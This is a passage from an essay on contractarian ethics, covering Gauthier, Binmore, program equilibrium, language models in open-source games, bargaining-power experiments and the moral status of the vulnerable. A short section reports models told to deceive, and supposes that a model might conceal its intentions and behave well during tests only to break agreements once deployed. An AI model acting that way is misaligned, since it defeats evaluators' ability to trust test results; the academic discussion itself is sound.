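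Michael Moehler objects that constrained maximization brings morality into the account of rationality, and so goes beyond traditional contractarianism. The objection has some force, since a constrained maximizer is willing to keep only fair agreements. If that willingness is part of being rational, Gauthier has not derived fairness from self-interest alone.

### Binmore's reply

Binmore avoids these problems by counting only self-enforcing agreements, which each party does best to keep as long as the others do. An agreement to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma fails this test, but by the folk theorem, many agreements among neighbors who keep meeting pass it. If someone can bind herself in advance, Binmore would say she is playing a different game.

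Gauthier and Binmore predict the same behavior in much of ordinary life, but they disagree about the last season before one of the farmers emigrates. Gauthier's constrained maximizers will still refrain from stealing if each can tell that the other is trustworthy. Binmore's farmers will steal, because neither can punish the other next year. If they have known the date all along, the threat of punishment won't deter stealing in the season before either, and cooperation may unravel backward from the end. Binmore's theory therefore requires that the farmers not know when their dealings will end.

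Binmore also accused Gauthier of contradicting the logic of game theory. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, thinks the accusation is mistaken. If a player's payoffs record whatever she would choose in the game, she can't rationally choose a lower payoff. But Sugden takes payoffs to record what she would choose when no other rational person is involved. That leaves open how she should choose when another rational person is involved, and Gauthier can answer that she should cooperate.

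Sugden sees constrained maximization as a kind of team reasoning, which he illustrates with two footballers. One must pass left or right, and the other must run left or right at the same moment. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 percent if both go right, and none otherwise. Both should obviously go right, but each has a reason to do so only if the other will. They can settle the matter by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?"

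Two constrained maximizers have the same difficulty. Each will cooperate if the other will, so they could both cooperate or both defect. Thinking as a team would resolve this. But unlike a footballer, who gains nothing by going left while his teammate goes right, a farmer gains by stealing from an honest neighbor, so someone who has not already joined the team can still ask why he should.

### Danielson's robots

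In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) turned Gauthier's idea into computer programs called "moral robots" and entered them in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma and of Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The robots could test one another's principles, which gave them the kind of knowledge Gauthier's argument requires. Moral robots did better than amoral ones, but a robot modeled on Gauthier's constrained maximizer could lose to a less scrupulous one.

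Four of the principles show why:

- An unconditional cooperator cooperates with everyone.
- A straightforward maximizer always defects in a single prisoner's dilemma.
- A conditional cooperator, the one closest to Gauthier's, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it.
- A reciprocal cooperator does so only if the other would otherwise defect.

Suppose each of them plays the farmers' game once against every type, including its own.

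| | Against unconditional | Against straightforward | Against conditional | Against reciprocal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Straightforward** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Conditional** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| **Reciprocal** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The reciprocal cooperator wins because it exploits the unconditional cooperator, which would cooperate with it anyway. Without unconditional cooperators, the conditional and reciprocal types would tie. A population of conditional cooperators can't stop unconditional cooperators from gradually increasing, because both types do equally well there. Once unconditional cooperators are common, straightforward maximizers have many of them to exploit. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by exploiting unconditional cooperators themselves.

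Koons argues that reciprocal cooperation can break down too. In his version, reciprocal cooperators insist on fair terms and also shun anyone who accepts unfair ones. Shunning loses them potential partners. Someone who insists on fair terms but shuns nobody avoids that loss and still benefits from the others' strictness, so people have a reason to stop shunning, then to accept unfair terms, and finally to demand them. Koons's remedy is a policy of dealing only with people who follow the same policy, including the shunning. This policy is stable once enough people follow it. But each idea of fairness has its own version of the policy, so people still have to settle on one.

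### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have since studied cases in which players can read each other completely. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then cooperates or defects. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple example, CliqueBot, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both farmers submit it, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that farmer gets at most 1. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. The objection about acting on a disposition doesn't arise, because the program makes the move and the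 farmer can't reconsider later.

CliqueBot would defect against a program that behaved identically but contained one extra space. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", avoids this by searching for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two DupocBots will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other will. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, which both programs find.

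Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. When programs could read each other fully, every population they sampled ended in full cooperation. The results of a few pairings depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs, and if the answer is not the one they assumed, 96 percent of the populations end in full cooperation. Programs generally cooperated less when they had less information about each other.

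They also proved a result that supports the Foole. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other program reads, the game's stable outcomes are the same as if neither program could read the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players therefore defect. Transparency helps only if it reveals what a program will actually do.

Programs that read each other's code can still sustain unfair terms, including very unequal divisions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that a version of the folk theorem, which allows such outcomes, holds for these programs even when they play only once.

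### Language models as players

Ordinary programs have proved hard to read. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 strategies written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, even with the strategies' names hidden.

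Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model write programs to play against each other. They told some copies of the model to maximize their payoffs honestly, others to use deception where it helped, and others simply to maximize. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both an honest and a deceptive population could be stable. In a more complex coin-collecting game, the simple maximizers took over. The programs relied on reading their opponents' code mostly at the start, then relied on their opponents' past behavior. Because the players met repeatedly, Binmore could explain the cooperation as well as Gauthier could.

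Glass used a game with no history, in which one player has 60 units and either splits them evenly with the other player or keeps them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English, and a language model reads both documents and makes the choice. Glass matched nine strategies against one another in both roles. The strategy that always takes came last, and the one that always shares came second to last. The winner, Mirror, shares with any strategy that would share with it.

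The second-placed strategy also takes from unconditional sharers, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does. It would have won if Chivalry, which placed third, had been absent. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Taking from unconditional sharers therefore wins only if no other strategy defends them. But when Glass simulated strong selection from 2,000 random starting populations, the unconditional sharers died out in about 80 percent and survived under Chivalry's protection in the rest.

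Models that act for themselves seem to behave more like the Foole when they can't read each other's policies. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in social dilemmas with repeated play, reputations, mediators and contracts. Glass reports its finding that models that reason better defect more readily when they play only once, and suggests that they might cooperate if they could read the other player's policy. They may sometimes need less information than that, since *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that signs of similarity can lead models to cooperate.

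In Glass's game, the document a player writes determines the player's choice, so a player can't write one strategy and follow another. Nothing forces a language model to act on the intentions it describes, so the other party has to judge whether the description is true.

If models get better at hiding what they will do, q rises in Gauthier's formula, and constraint eventually stops being advantageous unless p rises too. Testing a model beforehand may not help much. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests deter cheating only if the model can't tell them apart from real interactions. A model that can tell the difference may keep every agreement during testing, then break the first important one afterward.

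## Whether moral judgment follows bargaining power

Harman thought that people's moral opinions reflect an unequal bargain, and Binmore expects a society's sense of fairness to drift toward the terms that open bargaining would produce. Mackie said less about power, but he too thought moral rules grew out of people's dealings with one another. These are claims about how people think, but until recently psychologists had hardly tested the claims about power. Most of their experiments on agreement and morality involved parties with equal power.

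### The wedding ring and the cheap watch

For *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2024) registered their predictions and then ran five experiments with 3,025 participants in the United States. In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. To get both back, one man has to climb down and get muddy while the other holds the rope. Frank has less bargaining power because he loses much more if they can't agree.

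Six other stories have the same structure. In one, two colleagues are closing a deal, and only one of them will get a $100,000 bonus. Participants rated how morally appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to do the unpleasant job, or to refuse to do it himself. The scale ran from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning neither appropriate nor inappropriate.

| | Stronger party | Weaker party |
|---|---|---|
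| Asks the other to do the job (seven stories) | 60 | 42 |
| Refuses to do the job (seven stories) | 53 | 32 |
| Asks, ring and watch only | 62 | 39 |
| Refuses, ring and watch only | 59 | 32 |

People thus rated the same behavior as worse when it came from the man with more to lose. The difference was largest in the story about the bonus, where refusing scored 69 for the stronger man and 21 for the weaker. It was smallest in the story about two painters who had to rescue their canvases from the rain, where asking scored 53 for the stronger man and 49 for the weaker, a gap that could be due to chance. In another experiment, participants also judged the weaker man more harshly on blame, wrongness and character. But 53 is barely above neutral, so people tolerated the stronger man's refusal more than they approved of it.

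The size of the power gap hardly mattered. Le Pargneux and Cushman expected the weaker man's refusal to look worse the more he stood to lose. They varied his stakes by replacing the ring with a bracelet or a gold chain and by setting the bonus at $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000. As the stakes rose, the average rating across the seven stories went from 33 to 31 and stayed there.

Bargaining theory may predict this result, because the job in these stories can't be shared. Suppose the ring is worth 100 to Frank, the watch is worth 10 to Sam, and avoiding the climb down is worth 4 to each man.

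| Who climbs down | Frank's gain | Sam's gain | Nash product | Larger relative concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 96 | 10 | 960 | 0.04 |
| Sam | 100 | 6 | 600 | 0.40 |

The Nash solution assigns Frank to go down the well, as it would for any ring worth more than 10. He already has the whole job, so raising the ring's value can't increase his share. To test whether judgments follow the size of the gap, researchers need a task that people can divide, such as a week of chores.

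Economists have come closer to testing this in experiments with money. Le Pargneux and Cushman review experiments in which both strong and weak players considered it fair for the stronger one to get more than half. They also cite studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it. People thought the second player deserved more when she had more power. However, players with an advantage also tend to judge fairness in their own favor.

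### What the stories can't settle

Le Pargneux and Cushman argue that their results are harder to explain on Gauthier's theory or Binmore's, because both theories limit the influence of bargaining power. The ring case doesn't seem to support this. Frank also goes down under Gauthier's rule, because the largest relative concession is then 0.04 instead of 0.40. Gauthier's Lockean proviso changes nothing, because neither man got his fallback by making the other worse off. Binmore's egalitarian solution also starts from the existing fallbacks, and if a unit counts the same for both men, their gains are closest to equal when Frank goes.

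Scanlon's contractualism might give the same answer. Le Pargneux and Cushman credit a reviewer with the point that nobody could reasonably reject the principle that whoever has more at stake should act. Participants may have had this principle in mind without thinking about bargaining. The researchers accept that this is plausible, and suggest that the principle is a shortcut that usually gives the same result as negotiation. They consider a utilitarian explanation less likely, because people would have to make rather elaborate assumptions about how much each man would enjoy the outcome.

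One way to separate power from stakes is to let one man walk away more easily. In the last experiment, an established plumber and an electrician new to the area can win a big project together, but the plumber could easily find other work. Across five such stories, the effect was much smaller. Participants rated asking at 54 for the stronger party and 52 for the weaker, and refusing at 40 and 33. On average, they still thought it somewhat inappropriate for the stronger party to refuse. Much of the effect in the ring story may therefore come from how much Frank has at stake. An earlier story about sharing a cab is evidence against this, since it also gave one man a better alternative and produced a 15-point gap for asking.

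The exception among the five stories involves real hardship. The heating has failed in a building where two men live, and a snowstorm is coming. Jason can stay with his partner, but Ronald will have to sit through the storm at home. Participants rated a request from Ronald slightly higher than one from Jason, though the difference could be due to chance. Le Pargneux and Cushman suggest that people assumed something was stopping Ronald from calling the repair company himself, and that Jason seemed lazy. It may also be that desperate need doesn't lower people's moral standing the way a valuable ring does. We can't tell from a single story which explanation is right, but the question matters a great deal for cases like Omar's well, where Ruth will die without water.

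In most of the stories, the weaker man risks losing something valuable, such as a wedding ring or a $100,000 bonus, but not his health or safety. Nobody has gained his advantage by force, and both men benefit even when the weaker one does the job. Le Pargneux and Cushman expect people to condemn a mafia boss who uses his power for extortion, so they think the effect depends on mutual benefit. They also note that they used only twelve stories, each about two men with common American names who meet once, and that their online participants had nothing at stake. The experiments do not test Harman's claim that inequality between rich and poor explains why the duty to help is weaker than the duty not to harm.

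### Approximating a negotiation

People rarely negotiate before making a moral judgment, so a theory based on bargaining has to explain what they do instead. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues propose that ideal moral judgments match what rational bargainers would agree to, and that people approximate this ideal using a reasonable amount of time and effort. By "contractualism" they mean agreement for mutual benefit, shaped partly by what each party would have without a deal, which is close to what philosophers call contractarianism.

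They illustrate it with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving every token to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would never agree to that. The Nash solution gives each person five, which Levine and colleagues think is closer to most people's idea of a fair split.

The theory includes several ways to save effort. People can imagine how a negotiation would go instead of holding one, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. They can rely on a rule that has worked in similar cases, or put standard weights on different people's welfare. When no rule exists, they can universalize, asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. Levine and colleagues argue that the theory brings together following rules and weighing consequences, which psychologists usually treat as rival kinds of thinking. The theory also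 explains why people change their rules, since they have reason to renegotiate when circumstances change.

In *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024), Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested virtual bargaining with stories about property. A stranger offers a man money to do something to his neighbor's house, such as painting it blue, while the neighbor is away and can't be asked. Participants were more willing to permit this when the payment was large compared with the damage. A strict rule against interfering with other people's property would forbid it at any price. The result makes sense if participants were working out whether the neighbor would have accepted.

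An earlier paper, *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), presented participants with a fisherman who wants to use a powerful new hook in a lake. The fish would survive if one person used the hook but die out if many did. Participants objected more when many others also wanted to use the hook than when nobody else did. He would be the only one using it in either case, so they can't have been judging only the harm he would do.

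Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun (2022) report in *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* that contractualist concerns affect people's own moral decisions as well as their judgments. In related work, people made choices more typical of contractualism when asked to imagine the affected parties talking and deciding together.

These experiments support the claim that people think about agreement, but they provide little evidence about power. The theory gives a reason to expect power to matter more in some judgments than in others. Someone who imagines Frank and Sam negotiating will notice that Frank is more desperate, whereas asking what would happen if everybody used the new hook doesn't require knowing how anyone would fare without a deal. So a finding that power had no effect could mean that people had universalized in this way, which makes the theory hard to refute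 unless researchers can predict which method people will use. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should choose among such methods too.

### The objections of 2026

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, Malter and Metcalfe asked people about two scenarios that each have a rational bargaining solution. More than 80 percent considered the solution immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was the most common answer in the other.

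This is a serious problem for the claim that bargaining solutions are people's moral ideal. It is less serious for the claim that judgments respond to power, because people can give a strong party more leeway and still dislike the result. The ratings in the plumber experiment are consistent with this. An error theorist can accept both findings, since she doesn't need the terms of a bargain to look moral to people who haven't yet adopted them. But she needs people to be willing to live by the terms, and they may refuse terms that disgust them.

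Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, say the theory conflates contractarianism and contractualism. They argue that when parties are unequal, explaining people's moral judgments requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. If people bring those principles to the bargains they imagine, the principles can't come from those bargains. Gauthier had the same difficulty with his proviso. A supporter of the theory could answer that fairness principles themselves come from earlier agreements. That is plausible for splitting a restaurant bill, but much less so for the basic rights of people who have never had any bargaining power. Levine and colleagues had already acknowledged in a footnote that many people believe in such rights.

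A different complaint is that the theory leaves out what morality feels like. Stanford and Poulin argue in *The difference between street parking and slavery* that people experience moral obligations as imposed on them from outside, and don't feel free to change or ignore them as they would an agreement. Mackie would have agreed about the experience, which he thought was the source of the error in ordinary moral thought. This experience doesn't rule out that morality began in bargaining, because children who learn a rule from their parents usually don't see anyone negotiate it. But a theory of moral psychology then has to explain why people forget, or never knew, that the rule was negotiable.

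Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, doubt that people are good at imagining negotiations. Real negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them, and they often still misunderstand the other side after talking to it. Simulated bargains are therefore likely to favor the person simulating them. People also accept outcomes they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair, which resource-rational contractualism largely ignores. Mullen and Bauman also say that a complete theory has to consider whether existing hierarchies of power are just. An error theorist denies that there is a fact about this, but a theory of how people think still has to explain why they ask.

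Other commentators wondered why people disapprove of exchanges that everyone involved has consented to. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory can't easily explain judgments about those who can't bargain, and that rival theories can explain more than the theory's supporters admit.

Levine and colleagues replied in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026) that the commentaries had clarified the theory's limitations, and they revised it accordingly. They had not claimed in their original article that the theory covered all of moral psychology. This limited scope protects the theory from counterexamples such as animals, but it also weakens the support that Harman and Binmore can draw from it, because their accounts concern the origins of morality, or at least of fairness, in general.

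### Unequal norms between equal groups

Experiments with individuals can't show how a whole society ends up with unequal terms. André, Debove and colleagues (2022) approached this question with an evolutionary model. In it, people gain both from each deal and from looking like good partners for later ones, which leads them to maximize a version of the Nash product. If evolution always worked this way, unequal terms would be a sign of unequal positions.

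Simulations of repeated bargaining suggest otherwise. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young built an influential one in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (2001). Pairs of simulated people play the demand game from the dispute over Gauthier's symmetry assumption. Here each player can demand only 30, 50 or 70 units, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100. Players remember what recent partners demanded and usually choose what would have done best against them, but occasionally pick at random.

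The researchers then labeled everyone either Red or Blue. The labels don't affect anyone's abilities or fallback, but people can remember how partners with each label behaved. Suppose that of the last ten Blues one Red met, six demanded 70, two demanded 50 and two demanded 30. Demanding 30 from the next Blue will get him 30, while demanding 50 would get him an average of 20 and demanding 70 an average of 14, so he demands 30. Blues who meet Reds like him learn to demand 70, which makes 30 an even better choice for Reds. Chance events early on can therefore establish a norm under which Blues get 70 and Reds get 30, and the norm can last a very long time.

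Differences in power make such norms more likely to favor the strong. Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor studied this in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (2016), the source of Le Pargneux and Cushman's example of a professor and a graduate student writing a paper together. Suppose Reds and Blues each demand either 30 or 70. A Blue who gets nothing when both demand 70 should demand 70 only if more than 43 percent of Reds demand 30. If he has a fallback of 20, he should demand 70 once more than 20 percent of Reds demand 30. The group with the better fallback therefore starts making high demands sooner, and the other group learns to demand less.

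A group can also lose out just by being small. Bruner described this in *Minority (Dis)advantage in Population Games*, and O'Connor explored it further in *The Cultural Red King Effect* and her book *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). If 10 Reds and 90 Blues meet at random, about nine in ten of a Red's meetings are with Blues, while about one in ten of a Blue's are with Reds. Reds therefore learn to deal with Blues about nine times as fast as Blues learn to deal with Reds.

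Fast learning is a disadvantage when the lowest demand does best at first. Suppose that in both groups, 30 percent of people start by demanding 30 from the other group, 25 percent demand 50, and 45 percent demand 70. Demanding 30 then yields an average of 30, demanding 50 yields 27.5, and demanding 70 yields 21. The Reds soon switch to 30. By the time most Blues have met Reds often enough to adjust, the Reds are demanding 30, so the Blues do best by demanding 70.

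Being small can also help a group. If 60 percent of each group had started by demanding 30, 10 percent by demanding 50 and 30 percent by demanding 70, demanding 70 would have yielded the most, and the Reds would have moved to it first. But O'Connor found that minorities tend to do worse across her models, and that the effect is stronger when people dislike risk or when discriminatory norms already exist.

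The simulated people are very simple and make no moral judgments. To apply the models to morality, we have to assume that people come to regard a common division as fair, as Binmore thinks they do. If they do, the models count against part of Harman's and Binmore's account. In the versions with equal fallbacks, neither group had more power in any single meeting, yet one ended up with more than twice as much as the other. A moral norm that favors the rich could therefore result from their power or from a forgotten accident.

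### Does its origin count against a norm?

Philosophers call an argument debunking if it shows that people would hold a belief whether or not it was true. If the order in which the two groups learned is the only reason the Reds think it right that Blues get 70, that history debunks their belief. An error theorist never took the norm for a moral fact, so its history matters to her mainly because people can learn from it whether they could get something better.

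Suppose the Blues get 70 because each has another partner who would give him 60. The Reds can't expect to get 50 from them, no matter how they came to accept 30. If the 70 arose by accident and nobody has a fallback, the Blues would settle for 50 as soon as the Reds stopped accepting less. Learning that a norm arose by accident therefore weakens it more than learning that it rests on power, as long as the power still exists. This is nearly the opposite of the usual moral reaction, which is to object more strongly to terms imposed by the strong.

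People hurt by an accidental norm may still have to give up a lot to change it. Suppose all the Reds start demanding 50 instead of 30, and each Blue needs five failed meetings before he stops demanding 70. With 50 people in each group, each Red has about five failed meetings and loses 150 units, which he recovers after eight meetings at the new rate. With 10 Reds and 90 Blues, each Red has 45 failed meetings and loses 1,350 units, which he recovers after 68. Onlookers may make the change harder still. Le Pargneux and Cushman found that people judge a refusal more harshly when it comes from the weaker side, and they conclude that reducing inequality may require people to act against some of their own moral intuitions.

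## What happens to those with little to offer

The simulated Reds had one thing to bargain with, since a Blue got nothing whenever a Red turned him down. Some people, and most animals, can't make anyone worse off by refusing to cooperate. Self-interested bargainers may have no reason to extend moral rules to them.

### Hume's weaker creatures

In his *Enquiries*, David Hume imagined a species that lives among humans and is rational, but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. Sugden quotes Hume's conclusion that the laws of humanity would bind us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we would be under no restraint of justice toward them. They also could not own property. Baier, in *Hume on Resentment*, notes that Hume would not even call our dealings with them society, because he thought society requires a degree of equality, and here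 we would command and they would obey.

Hume excluded some creatures from justice because we could take what they produced without their agreement, not because they had nothing to offer. They could obey orders, so they could be very useful. He saw that this idea was dangerous. He wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to think of the native peoples in this way, and had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

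Gauthier accepted a similar conclusion about real cases, writing in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people with some congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt 2022) quotes Peter Vallentyne's reading, which adds children and future generations to the list. None of these groups offers today's able-bodied adults anything those adults couldn't get on their own.

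Gauthier expected some of his conclusions to offend readers' moral intuitions, and asked what weight such an objection could have "if morality is to fit within the domain of rational choice". For an error theorist, the objection has weight only if she shares the intuition when she chooses a morality, and the same is true of Southwood's objection about the powerless.

### Left out, or included on poor terms

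Suppose meeting a person's basic needs takes 30 units a year. Alice can produce 10, so the others lose 20 by including her, and self-interested people will leave her out. Beth can produce 34. The others gain by including her, but that leaves only 4 units to bargain over. Beth can't hold out for them, so she may get little more than 30.

Beth lacks bargaining power, but an offer from another community would improve her terms. Alice won't get such an offer, because every community would lose by taking her in. If a new tool let her produce 31, her share would jump from nothing to at least 30. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, also distinguishes people by whether including them makes the others' shares larger or smaller.

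People also contribute by holding back, as Luke does when he leaves his piano alone so that Matthew can play. Some philosophers have hoped to include everyone this way, since even a severely disabled person can obey the law. Eriksson replies that self-interested people won't give anything in return for restraint from someone who couldn't do much damage anyway. Sisson and DeNicolo, who define contributing as leaving others in peace to pursue their own gains, accept that contributing in this way doesn't entitle anyone to a share of resources. Under their definition, the others must not attack Alice but may let her starve.

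### Disabled people and their carers

What Alice can produce depends partly on what other people have built. Someone who can't walk may be unable to work in an office with stairs but able to work in one with ramps. If the ramps cost 50, self-interested neighbors will build them if Alice's work would bring them 80, but not if it would bring them only 30.

Martha Nussbaum objected in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that contract theories conflate two questions, who makes the rules and whom the rules are for. Someone who can't negotiate may still need protection. Contractualists can separate the questions fairly easily, because a trustee can object on that person's behalf. Contractarians have a reason not to separate them, since they think people accept limits on their own conduct to get something in return.

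Eva Kittay pointed out in *Love's Labor* (1999) that contract theories also tend to underestimate the needs of carers. Suppose a couple have 20 units to divide, and each would have 8 if they separated. If they split the gain from staying together equally, each gets 10. Now suppose they have a disabled son, and only the mother would look after him if they separated, which would leave her with 2. The same rule then gives her 7 and her husband 13, so she loses 3 units because she wouldn't abandon her son.

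The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Susan Dimock's concern that women are especially exposed to this danger, because most cultures train girls to put other people's well-being first. Gauthier also warned that sociality can become "a source of exploitation". His test for a relationship is whether it would benefit both people if they had no affection for each other. In the couple's case, the test ignores the mother's attachment to her son, which returns her fallback to 8 and gives her 10. But her attachment may also be the only reason the bargainers consider her son at all, so ignoring it protects her at his expense.

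### Animals and future generations

A hen has eggs to offer, but people can take them without asking her. She is in the position of Hume's weaker creatures, and she also couldn't understand an agreement. Harman thought people protect animals mainly to be consistent, which he admitted was a weak motive.

People born 300 years from now can't reward or punish anyone alive today. A contractarian might appeal to the overlap between generations. The middle-aged will need the young to support them later, so they have a reason to leave the young a working economy, and the young will one day depend on their own children in the same way. This reasoning works well for schools and roads, which the young would notice the loss of immediately.

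The bargain works badly for a problem like a canister of toxic waste that will start to leak in 300 years. Nobody alive now will be alive then, so nobody we can bargain with has a selfish reason to demand that we seal it properly. The young could make a practice of withholding support from old people who had neglected the canister, and the practice could sustain itself if each generation feared losing the next one's support. But for almost three centuries, everyone would save money by abandoning the practice.

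### Pacts among the powerful

Women and nonwhite people have always had plenty to offer, yet powerful groups have still denied them the protection of the rules. Pateman's *The Sexual Contract* and Mills's *The Racial Contract* trace this exclusion to pacts among those who benefit from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a pact is often unspoken. Under its terms, members value the lives of their own group more highly, keep political power from everyone else, and regard themselves as intellectually superior.

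In their joint book *Contract and Domination* (2007), Pateman described a "settler contract" by which colonists took native peoples' land, and Mills extended his theory to gender and class, calling the general pattern the domination contract. Pateman thinks contract theory inherently permits domination. Mills wants to keep the theory but start from existing injustice and ask how people could rationally end it. Since he assumes people are moral equals, his positive theory is contractualist.

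Contractarians reply that such pacts are irrational, because women and nonwhite people can benefit from cooperation and benefit others in return. This is right only if the dominant group would gain more from cooperation than from force. In the earlier example, a strong group did better by dominating a weaker one, getting 15 rather than the 11 it got when the two were equals.

These histories are also a reason to be careful about who counts as having little to offer. The legal scholar Patricia Williams observed that contract thinking treated white men as independent and Black people and women as dependent and irrational, although everyone depends on other people. A group that would have to share with outsiders has an interest in believing that they can't contribute. If the group controls schools and jobs, it can make that belief partly true.

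### Insurance and trust

Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that self-interested people would include most disabled people and all carers in the bargain. Many disabled people already contribute, and others could do so with rehabilitation, which pays for itself. For those whom rehabilitation can't help, Becker proposed social insurance that guarantees a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. Healthy people might want such a scheme, since any of them could have an accident.

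Suppose care costs $40,000 a year and a healthy person has a 1 percent chance of needing it. Healthy people who insure only one another pay $400 each. If one in a hundred members already needs the care, an equal premium comes to about $800, so the healthy would do better to keep such people out. They would accept equal premiums if they didn't know who was healthy, but then they would be behind something like Rawls's veil of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a contractualist could defend equal premiums as terms nobody could reasonably reject, but would have to explain why the same argument doesn't cover every other kind of bad luck.

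Insuring children before conception helps a little. A couple planning to have a child don't know whether the child will be disabled, so they could insure at the ordinary rate. This would cover many people disabled from birth, if their parents cared enough to pay.

Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggested that severely disabled people contribute by trusting others. Agreements are easier to enforce when people trust one another, and someone who depends on others for care can choose to put aside her fear of neglect and so improve the climate of trust for everyone. Eriksson doubts that the benefit would cover the cost, because able-bodied people can be trusting too, and disabled people vary in temperament as much as anyone else. She also doubts that dependent people reciprocate their carers' help with love, because some aren't affectionate and some carers aren't lovable. Someone who must make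 her carer feel loved in order to be fed also can't safely complain if he mistreats her.

Silvers and Francis might do better to argue that abandoning disabled people damages trust among everyone else. A worker who watches her neighbors abandon a disabled person may wonder how they will treat her when she is old. This gives people a reason to look after anyone whose fate could plausibly become their own, but a weaker reason to look after people with conditions that one can only be born with.

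### Protection through people who care

Andrew Cohen proposed a way to include animals in the bargain. In his example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also accepts duties toward his dog, Rosko. If she later hurts Rosko, she wrongs Bob and also wrongs the dog, because the agreement gave Rosko standing of his own. Parents could secure protection for a disabled child in the same way.

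Julia Tanner objected that such protection depends on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect dogs and ignore rats, or protect dogs only until it becomes inconvenient. Eriksson makes a related point about disabled children, whose parents usually die before them. Some will still have partners or friends who love them, but others will have nobody. Contractors readily care about their grandchildren, but probably not about the people living near the canister in 300 years.

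Bob also has to offer Jane something in return for Rosko's protection, because she gives something up by accepting the duty. If she knows how much he loves the dog, she can ask for more. The mother faced the same problem. Gauthier avoided it by assuming that the parties take no interest in one another's interests, but if Bob took no interest in Rosko's, he wouldn't ask for the dog's protection at all.

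### Vanderschraaf's repeated game

Peter Vanderschraaf argued in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011) that a theory based on mutual advantage doesn't need to assume that only contributors can have a claim to the benefits of cooperation. He used a game to show that self-interested people could share with those who never contribute. He developed the argument in *Strategic Justice* (2019), which sets out to explain why justice requires giving the most vulnerable a share.

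Eriksson describes how the game works. People meet in pairs, with new partners each period, and nobody knows when the game will end. An active person is sometimes a provider, who produces a good, and sometimes a recipient, who can accept the provider's offer or destroy the good. An inactive person can only take what she gets. Everyone follows these rules:

- A provider offers half of the good to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one.
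- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects every offer from a guilty one.
- A person becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half.

Inactive people can't punish a greedy provider, but the provider's later partners do it for them. If he expects enough further periods, he does better by sharing.

Whether people gain from having these rules depends on how often they are inactive themselves. In a hard case that Eriksson reports, a woman meets only inactive partners whenever she provides. She still does better if everyone shares with inactive people, as long as she is inactive more than 29.29 percent of the time. We can reproduce this figure by assuming that she is always either providing or inactive, and that the value of a share is proportional to the square root of its size. If the whole good is worth 100, half of it is then worth about 71.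 She always gets 71 if everyone shares. If nobody shares with inactive people, she gets 100 when she provides and nothing when she is inactive, so she averages more than 71 only if she is inactive less than about 29 percent of the time.

Now suppose there are twelve people, two of whom are permanently inactive. In each period, six of the other ten provide, and each provider meets one of the six inactive people. The table shows average payoffs on the same scale.

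| Rule for providers | Each of the ten | Each of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Share with nobody who is inactive | 60 | 0 |
| Share with everyone | 71 | 71 |
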